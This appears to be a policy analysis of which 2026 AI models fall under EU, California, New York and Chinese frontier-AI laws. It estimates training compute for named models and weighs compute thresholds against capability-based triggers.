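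| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | At least 9.7 × 10^24 (likely); 34 trillion tokens | Undeterminable | Open weights and DeepSeek's own services | Yes (likely) | No (likely) | Yes (likely) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Undeterminable; 40 trillion tokens | Yes (certain) | Open weights | Undeterminable | No (likely) | Yes (likely) |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Undeterminable; 42 trillion tokens | Undeterminable | Open weights | Undeterminable | No (likely) | Yes (likely) |

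Only four of the 36 legal answers in the last three columns are certain. The three states share a column because their definitions match. New York's law also requires a link to the state, which a model sold publicly through an API almost certainly has.

### The closed flagships

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the compute behind their new flagship models. In the EU this matters less than it might seem, because the legal test compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. These three are among the most advanced, and they beat each other on different tests. For example, Anthropic's own table shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%, according to TecAdmin. None of the companies could easily argue that its model falls short of the frontier.

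Whether the state laws cover a model depends entirely on compute, and the public evidence is indirect. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models that California's test captures, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Both companies have since released stronger models, and it seems unlikely that these used less compute. The evidence for Google is weaker and rests mainly on the rank of its model and the size of its business. There is even less evidence for Meta.

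Brookings claims that no current model reaches the compute threshold, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates. Yet it counts five to eight companies under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The two claims are consistent only if every one of those companies had started a training run large enough to reach the threshold and not yet finished it.

A company that clearly has one frontier model may have others that don't qualify. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, for roughly 20% of the cost, and it puts both models in "Critical", the top cybersecurity category of its own safety framework. If Sol took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, California would not require a transparency report for it, and OpenAI's published framework could leave it out.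 Outsiders can't tell whether it did. In the EU, Sol's benchmark results alone would be a strong argument for putting it in the upper tier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. Both fall on the same side of a compute threshold because safeguards add little or no compute.

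### Mistral Large 4 in full

The French company Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The general release followed on 5 November. The model is a mixture of experts, so the compute formula should include only the active parameters. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gives 49 billion active parameters for the preview, and Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion for the released version, out of 1.05 trillion in total.

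Turning the formula round gives the number of training tokens that would bring the model to a threshold:

tokens needed = threshold ÷ (6 × active parameters)

With 49 billion active parameters, the model reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 340 trillion. With 52 billion, the figures are 32 trillion and 320 trillion.

Mistral does not seem to have published how many tokens it used. Other developers' figures suggest a range from 15.5 trillion (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2) to 33 trillion (DeepSeek's V4 Pro), according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

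| If Mistral pre-trained on | Compute with 49 billion active parameters | Compute with 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, like Kimi K2 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 30.5 trillion, like Kimi K2.5 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 33 trillion, like DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

In the third row, the preview and the release fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold because they differ by three billion parameters.

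These totals leave out reinforcement learning. When Mistral announced the preview, it described that training as "still in flight" and the model as "showing no signs of saturation", so the total has probably risen since. If Mistral trains on every token the model writes during reinforcement learning, at eight operations per active parameter for each token, the total would pass 10^25 operations after about 1.2 trillion of these tokens if pre-training used 30.5 trillion, or after about 12 trillion if it used only 15.5 trillion. Twelve trillion is a lot but not absurd for a reasoning model.

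The hardware doesn't settle the question either. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, but gives no training time. A Blackwell chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 times that of an H100. At 50% utilisation, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in about eight months. In 8-bit arithmetic it could take half as long. Mistral could therefore easily have reached the lower threshold, but the upper one would have taken months of the whole cluster's time, and Mistral uses the same infrastructure to run the public preview.

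Mistral Large 4 has probably passed 10^25 FLOP, or will soon if the reinforcement learning continues. It is very unlikely to be near 10^26, which would take nearly ten times as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Mistral's revenue doesn't matter under the US state laws.

Mistral would have a real case for rebutting the EU's presumption. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Google reports 61 for Gemini 4 Neon, though perhaps on a different version of the index. A gap that large, with compute only just above the threshold, is roughly the evidence the Commission's guidelines call for.

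That case is weakest on cybersecurity. The preview scored 81.7% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, which tests whether a model can reproduce and then fix a real software vulnerability, and Mistral advertises this as the highest score of any model. Some rivals scored near zero because they refused the task, so the ranking is not very informative. On another of the firm's three cyber tests, DeepsecBench-AA, Mistral Large 4 scored 16% and GPT-6 Astra 37%. Still, the Commission could cite Mistral's own claim against it, and the Act doesn't specify whether matching the frontier in one field is enough.

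Mistral also reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument for rebuttal.

Mistral doesn't state in its documents how it classifies Mistral Large 4, according to news.at. Companies need a separate commercial licence to offer the model as a service to others, so it probably doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral would then have to document the model's training compute and give the documentation to the AI Office on request, which would make it a little easier for the office to find out how the model is classified.

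### The Chinese models

DeepSeek V4 Pro is as close to the EU threshold as Mistral Large 4, but DeepSeek has published most of the figures. Its technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. With The Decoder's figure of 33 trillion:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

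This figure covers only pre-training, and another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take V4 Pro over the threshold. Distillation from DeepSeek's own models is central to its later training, according to The Decoder, and the Commission's guidelines require providers to count the compute used to generate private training data. They also count compute used for updates. DeepSeek released the model in April, and Tom's Hardware lists a version numbered 0813, presumably an update from 13 August. V4 Pro is therefore probably above the threshold now, though DeepSeek could have estimated 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith.

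Kimi K3 is a clearer case. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on only 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Moonshot AI used for the much smaller K2 in 2025. If K3 was trained on 30.5 trillion tokens, as K2.5 was, it would be at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Qwen4-Max, with 71 billion active parameters, would reach 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used.

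GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro have about 40 billion active parameters each. If each was trained on 33 trillion tokens, pretraining would have used roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and whether the total passes 10^25 would depend on how much compute reinforcement learning added. The parameter count alone is not enough to calculate either model's total.

All five developers are far from the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. Even Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it. California's law therefore almost certainly doesn't cover MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but it probably covers Grok 4.7, even though both models score 56 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, the highest score in the Tom's Hardware comparison.

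The revenue test changes none of the answers in the table. Every developer that has probably passed 10^26 operations also earns more than $500 million, and every developer whose revenue is in doubt is well below 10^26. DeepSeek is the usual example of a small company with a strong model, but the state laws also miss the models of Xiaomi and Alibaba, which earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The test will start to matter when a company like Moonshot AI, or a heavily funded lab with no sales, crosses the compute threshold.

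Whether China's rules apply depends on whether a company offers its model to the mainland public, and these companies do. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* notes that DeepSeek runs V4 on its own services as well as publishing the weights. The answers in the last column are only "likely" because a filing belongs to a service, and a company may update the model behind it several times. But this is the only column the public could check, since a service must show users the name and filing number of the model it relies on.

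### What developers have declared

A developer can settle some of these questions by acknowledging that a law covers it. Few such acknowledgements are public so far, and most are ambiguous.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories of the EU's code. Signing doesn't mean a company has a systemic-risk model, because the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of general-purpose models. The list also includes Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and WRITER, which sells AI tools to businesses.

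xAI's partial signature reveals more. It signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company that expected to stay out of the upper tier would have had little reason to sign that chapter alone.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. None of the Chinese developers in the table is on the Commission's list of signatories either. The code is voluntary, so not signing it doesn't affect whether the Act covers a developer. An upper-tier provider that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

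Under California's SB 53, only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, so a company that publishes one under the law, as Anthropic did in December 2025, is in effect accepting that it has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The framework doesn't have to give compute figures, so it may not show which of the company's models are above the threshold. A general safety policy is weaker evidence, because several labs had one before the law existed.

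New York will soon have the clearest record of which developers its law covers, because large frontier developers must register through the portal that the state opened on 10 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. The Paypers also says the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue but omits the compute test, without which thousands of companies with no AI models would have to register.

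If Meta isn't on New York's list in January, either it has no model above 10^26 operations with a link to New York, or it disagrees with the state about how to count them.

### What outsiders can check

There seem to be no outside estimates of the training compute for any closed flagship model released in 2026. The companies publish details such as prices, context windows, benchmark scores and retirement dates. Of the eight November releases TecAdmin covers, only Qwen4-Max comes with a count of active parameters.

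Researchers can still estimate training compute, but their methods get weaker as companies disclose less. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to have passed that threshold. It then estimated each candidate's compute, often without enough information from the developer to do so directly. This is a sensible way to search, but the result is partly circular for legal purposes, because the AI Act uses compute as evidence of capability and Epoch AI used capability to choose which models to check for compute. The method is least reliable for models that are strong for their compute, because they score like much larger ones.

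In September, Epoch AI also began publishing estimates of how much computing capacity the largest developers use for research, training and serving customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates can show that a company had enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, but not whether it made one run of that size or several smaller ones.

A small disclosure would fix this. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, whose developers planned its pre-training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. Under the same assumptions as for Mistral's cluster, that chip count and duration give a total of about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic the total could be twice that, which is still below 10^25. Mistral published the number of chips but apparently not the number of days, so its total can't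 be calculated the same way.

However, openness exposes a developer to more scrutiny. Because DeepSeek reported V4 Pro's parameters and tokens, anyone can see that the model is within 3% of the EU threshold and ask why DeepSeek hasn't announced a notification. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model of the same size, and none of the laws rewards a developer for publishing its compute.

Secrecy affects the state laws more than the EU's, because the Commission can demand a compute figure and can also argue from a model's capability. In California, a private researcher who suspects that a company has understated its compute has nothing to compare the claim with. Outsiders are not much better off in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" recording how they classified each model, their compute assumptions, their affiliates'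 revenue and their links to the state. Outsiders could use that memorandum to answer most of the questions in the table, but companies have no duty to publish it. According to Bot Mutiny, the incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from its public records law.

New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' safety frameworks. Both could look into whether companies have classified themselves correctly, but those most likely to have misclassified themselves won't have registered, so the centre would have no frameworks from them to review.

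### Where the gaps fall

None of the twelve models is likely to be covered by all five laws. The American flagships meet the EU test and probably the states' tests, but their makers don't offer them to the public in mainland China. The Chinese models meet China's test and several probably meet the EU's, but none used enough compute to fall under the American laws. The first model that all five laws cover will probably come from a large Chinese company such as Alibaba. Alibaba already has the revenue and the public services, but it would need a model with about seven times the estimated compute of Qwen4-Max.

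Mistral Large 4 is the clearest example of a model that only EU law covers. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is probably another, as long as Cursor doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China. Both are strong at programming or cybersecurity, yet were trained far below the American threshold. This group should grow as more mid-sized companies train models between the EU and American thresholds.

The largest gap in the American laws concerns open-weight Chinese models. Anyone in California can download Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a local company can build a product on either without it or the model's developer having any duty under SB 53. Even if Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the basic duties unless its group revenue also exceeded $500 million. California would also have to enforce those duties against a company in Beijing.

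Some models give their developers significant duties only in China. These include the two-person student chatbot, but also much stronger models. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and would need about 93 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it is probably below the EU's threshold. It scores 42 on the Intelligence Index, four points more than Mistral Large 4, which is probably above the threshold. Z.ai would have to file a public chatbot based on GLM-5.3-Flash in China, but the assessment for that filing is mostly about content. In Europe, Z.ai would have at most the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

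Mistral Small 4 has 6.5 billion active parameters, according to Mistral, and is far below both compute thresholds. Mistral also doesn't serve the Chinese public, so no law requires it to test the model for dangerous capabilities. That is probably the right result for Mistral Small 4, but it would be the same for a European or American model as strong as GLM-5.3-Flash, and for a specialist model that designs proteins, which might not count as a general-purpose model.

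## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

GLM-5.3-Flash probably took less compute to train than Mistral Large 4, yet it scores higher on a general benchmark index. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find dangerous models if such cases are rare, but it will miss many if they are common. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, and the models released since then provide some evidence.

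A compute threshold produces a false alarm when it covers a model that couldn't do serious harm, which wastes the developer's and the regulator's time. It produces a miss when a dangerous model stays below it, so nobody has to test that model. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

### The case for a filter and the case against it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of compute thresholds. It argues that more training compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of its errors in predicting text, and that lower loss usually goes with greater capability. It also argues that more capable models are more dangerous, because they are more useful to people who want to misuse them and because more people rely on them, so their failures do more damage.

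Each of the three links between training compute and danger is imperfect. Some abilities have become worse as models grew, and others have seemed to appear suddenly. Danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to danger, the correlation between compute and danger would be only about 0.5. The 0.8 is invented, but it illustrates why Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

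They still defend compute thresholds for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer using the same methods also can't cut compute without making the model worse, whereas it could deliberately make the model score badly on a benchmark. They therefore want compute to decide only which models get a closer look, and tests of capability and risk to decide which safeguards those models need. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they assess the risk in full.

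The main critique is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker shows that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters increasingly beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She attributes such gains to cleaner data and better training methods. She also notes that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of memorized private data, already increase with model size far below those thresholds.

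Her comparisons are weaker evidence against a filter than they seem. They rank models by parameter count, and a small model trained on far more text may not have used much less compute than a larger one. They also compare different generations, since BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024. A 2024 model could beat a 2022 model even if more compute always produced a more capable model within each year. But the laws set fixed thresholds that apply to models from every year, so her evidence does count against those.

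### More models cross the thresholds

If the compute of new models keeps rising, a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes passed 10^25 FLOP, the latest from mid-2025. It names another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. In May 2026, CSIS counted only about 18 models above 10^25, also using Epoch AI's estimates, so it presumably left out the more doubtful ones.

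Epoch AI rates its training compute estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models, low-precision for fourteen and speculative for ten. If a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

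In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP. A model counts as notable if, for example, it is widely cited, widely used or among the best of its time. Epoch AI first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be spread out below the largest run's in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, and that the number of notable models with known compute would grow by 18% a year.

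The median projection was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The range was 10 to 80 for 2027, depending mostly on how many companies could afford to train near the frontier, and 61 to 528 for 2030.

In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26, while the median projection implied more than ten by then. Reaching 30 by January seems unlikely. The projection counts models that share a pre-training run as one, so each of the five leading American developers would need about six separate training runs of that size.

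The projection may have been too high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's database, shows the number of notable models falling from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. These counts aren't directly comparable with the assumed 18% growth, which covers only models with a compute estimate, and researchers may still add 2025 models to the database.

The known count is probably also too low, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet in September 2026 the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, which dates from July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run would by then have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

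The leading companies have enough chips to train a model with 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A million H100s at 50% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days. A company couldn't put all its chips into one run, but 10^26 operations is no longer a large share of the biggest companies' capacity.

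The number of models above the threshold could rise without more false alarms, because every new one might be dangerous. Old models give the clearest evidence of false alarms. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. Yet Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in favour of thresholds, treats it as known that models like GPT-4 can't design bioweapons. A new model with the same abilities and compute as GPT-4 would still need a rebuttal to leave the EU's upper tier.

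There is much less evidence of false alarms at 10^26. The few models that have probably passed it were among the strongest of their time, so it is hard to argue that any was obviously harmless. This could change quickly if chips become cheap enough for companies behind the frontier to use that much compute.

### The same ability takes less compute

Compute thresholds miss more dangerous models as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this is the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation based on compute. Epoch AI's 2025 report cites estimates that training efficiency improves by 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

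| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency grows 1.8 times a year | Compute needed if it grows 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Under either estimate, a model with this ability could escape the state laws almost immediately, because training it would take less than 10^26 operations. It would fall below the EU threshold after about seventeen months at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one. The estimates differ too much for legislators to tell from them how often they would need to adjust a threshold.

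Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to cleaning and selecting the training data. Even if its developers had trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, pre-training would have taken only about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. But matching a model on several benchmarks is much easier than matching it on everything, and the comparison doesn't cover dangerous capabilities.

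GPT-5 may be a more serious case, because it was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If both claims are right, GPT-5 would have needed at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to pass 10^26, more than half of GPT-4.5's total. It may therefore have been below the 10^26 threshold that California adopted a month later. The GPT-4.5 estimate is imprecise, however, and if it is off by a factor of up to 2.2, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

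Open-weight models provide another test, because most of them come from companies with less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the best ones had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the analysis found a gap of three months.

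Other measures give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months. The estimate most relevant to dangerous capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

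Ordinary efficiency gains probably can't explain gaps this short. At the rates in the table, four to seven months of progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 10^25 FLOP, so efficiency gains alone would let it match a closed model trained with up to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the closed models it matched used more than 10^26 FLOP, something else must account for most of the difference.

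One possible explanation is distillation from stronger models, which would let developers get much of a large model's ability without its compute. Another is that the closed models used less compute than outsiders believe, which would mean the strongest models don't need 10^26 operations. Either would weaken the case for the threshold. A third possibility, less damaging to the threshold, is that open models do better on public benchmarks than in real use, so the true gap is longer than it looks.

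Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also criticizes thresholds for giving developers another incentive to save compute, on top of the commercial pressure that small companies already face. This effect is probably small. A run of 10^26 operations costs over $100 million, so a developer that could match the result with a tenth of the compute would do so even without a law. Heim and Koessler similarly describe efficiency gains as natural progress rather than deliberate evasion.

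### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of. The laws also count later training, which now looks like the better choice. Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute.

None of the laws counts the compute a model uses while answering, and this compute is harder to deal with. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best result.

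A model with 49 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, takes about 10^14 operations to generate a 1,000-token answer, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. If the user instead pays for 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the total is 6.3 × 10^17 operations, or 6,400 times as much. One H100 at 50% utilisation would take about 21 minutes to do this, which costs roughly 70 cents at $2 an hour. Real systems may be less efficient, but the extra reasoning still costs little compared with training a larger model.

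Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. An attacker can therefore buy more reasoning each year for the same money.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra reasoning could lift a model below a training threshold to the level of models above it, which threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements after training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At the upper end, it would match models covered by the state laws without being covered itself.

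Performance eventually stops improving as a model does more reasoning, and raising that plateau takes substantial research. A model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in reasoning. Extra attempts probably help most when the user can easily tell which one succeeded. For example, an attacker can run each piece of code to see whether it breaks into a test machine, but someone planning to make a pathogen can't check 64 different recipes so easily.

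Legislators can't just add this compute to the count, because the total would depend on what each user does with the model, which its developer can't know before release. As a partial solution, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that thresholds might cover systems above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and some systems above a lower figure. Such a rule would cover more models that reason well, but it would need to define them, and the lower figure would have the same problem with efficiency as the higher one.

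Reasoning at the time of use mainly causes training compute thresholds to miss models with dangerous capabilities. It can also make old test results unreliable, because they reflect how much reasoning the testers allowed, and a user who allows more might get better results.

### What the filter still catches

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence, because they never claimed that compute measures danger precisely. Their main argument is that new dangers would probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer's GPT-4-era article in favour of thresholds argues this on the grounds that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A threshold can be useful without ranking models correctly, as long as it covers the model that first acquires a dangerous ability.

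The record since then is mixed. GPT-5 broke the pattern at OpenAI, and Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller competitors, according to Transformer. Yet the best closed models still come from the few companies with the most chips, and open models trail them by months. The argument holds up better for comparing companies than for comparing individual models.

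Even if a compute threshold catches the first model with a dangerous ability, the advantage doesn't last long. Suppose a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is the first that can break into well-defended networks, and its developer must assess the risk under California's law. By Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, an open-weight model could have a similar ability about four months later. If that model used 2 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have no duties under the law, although anyone could download the weights and the developer couldn't take them back. The first developer's assessment could still help governments and software companies, but only if they learned of the result and acted on it within those months.

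Here the EU's lower threshold has a clear advantage, because it would probably cover the open model as well. It would also cause more false alarms, and how much they matter depends on what the rule requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for rules about process, such as registering a model with the government. A false alarm then means some unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns more about frontier models. The paper says that rules restricting what a company may do with its model need careful cost-benefit analysis. But it argues that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

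The state laws mostly regulate process, so more false alarms could be acceptable than a threshold of 10^26 is likely to cause. This supports a lower threshold in those states, at least for the least expensive duties. The EU requires adversarial testing and risk mitigation, which cost more, but it also allows developers to rebut the classification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises legislators to allow the metric itself to be replaced if it stops working.

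Heim and Koessler see better efficiency as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the models it covers are harmless as a reason to raise it. In 2026 both reasons apply to the EU threshold. Some models above 10^25 are far behind the frontier, while models close to the threshold are only months behind on cyber tasks, so no single threshold can fix both problems.

### Measuring the link directly

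Both sides rely mostly on indirect evidence. The leaderboard Hooker uses and Epoch AI's index both measure general ability. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate does concern a dangerous skill, but it compares models by date, not compute. None of these sources gives the share of models above a threshold that are harmless or the share of dangerous models below it, which are the figures a legislator would most want.

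Epoch AI's test of its own compute estimates comes closest to showing how strongly training compute and benchmark scores are related. The scores predicted compute to within a factor of 2.2 on average, so the two are clearly related. But Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also didn't use the method for reasoning models, which now include almost all the leading models, because the relationship might be different for them.

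A direct study would need models of about the same age with known training compute. Testers would remove the models' safeguards, give each model the same reasoning budget, and measure its skill at cyberattacks or at helping with biological weapons. They would also have to decide in advance what score counts as dangerous, and the error rates would depend on that cutoff.

Researchers could do this now around 10^25, because DeepSeek and some other open developers publish most of the figures needed to calculate compute. Around 10^26 they would need the companies' help, because the models that have probably passed that threshold are closed and their makers keep the compute secret. The states' threshold is therefore harder to test, though the EU could use its power to demand information to get some of the missing figures.

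## Capability triggers and the problem of testing to find out whether testing is required

Compute is a crude sign of danger, so a legislature might prefer a law based on what a model can do. Such a law could require safety testing for any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon or break into well-defended networks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend thresholds that match a law's purpose, and test results are the best match if the purpose is to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities.

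Capability triggers are hard to apply because developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on rules for the most capable models, proposed that a legal definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think dangerous, and that developers should be able to tell before building a model whether the law will cover it. The paper considered several definitions and found none "fully satisfying".

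The conflict between the two conditions leads to an argument that a capability trigger can't work:

1. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities should fall only on dangerous models.
2. Testing is the only way to find out whether a model is dangerous.
3. So a developer must test its model to learn whether it has to test it.
4. So the trigger either binds every developer, because each must run the tests to find out, or it binds nobody who chooses not to look.

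### Where the argument is weak

A duty to test can reasonably fall on any model with a high enough chance of being dangerous, because the purpose of testing is to find out whether it is. Hospitals likewise scan patients whose symptoms suggest a tumour, although most turn out not to have one. A duty to add safeguards, however, should fall only on models that are dangerous.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates the two duties as Heim and Koessler do, using compute as a first filter and capability to decide whether to add safety measures. Committee amendments to California's SB 53 took a similar approach in July 2025. According to the California Legislature, they required developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. These thresholds aren't circular, because they apply only to companies already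 in scope under the compute test.

Developers can also estimate a model's danger before training it, from the planned compute, the data, the performance of smaller versions and the capabilities of similar models. This evidence is enough to rule out that a billion-parameter chatbot could design pathogens. But it gives only a probability, which is least reliable for new kinds of model. *Frontier AI Regulation* found no rigorous way to determine in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. Two years later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still reported that governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after deployment, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model.

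A capability trigger is circular only if the test that decides whether a model is covered is the same test the law then requires. If an automated exam that takes an afternoon decides whether a model needs a three-month evaluation, the developer has to do some work first, but much less than the law might later require. The trigger is also not circular if someone other than the developer runs the first test.

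A trigger that binds everyone is not absurd if the first step takes little effort, just as everyone with an income has to work out whether they owe tax. A developer can avoid the rules by not testing only if the law depends on what the developer actually knows. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 did not depend on actual knowledge. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer that never ran a benchmark would still have been covered if that performance could reasonably have been expected.

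*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this clause was meant to keep the bill from becoming obsolete as training grew more efficient. Legislators later narrowed the bill's scope by dropping the clause and adding the $100 million cost condition.

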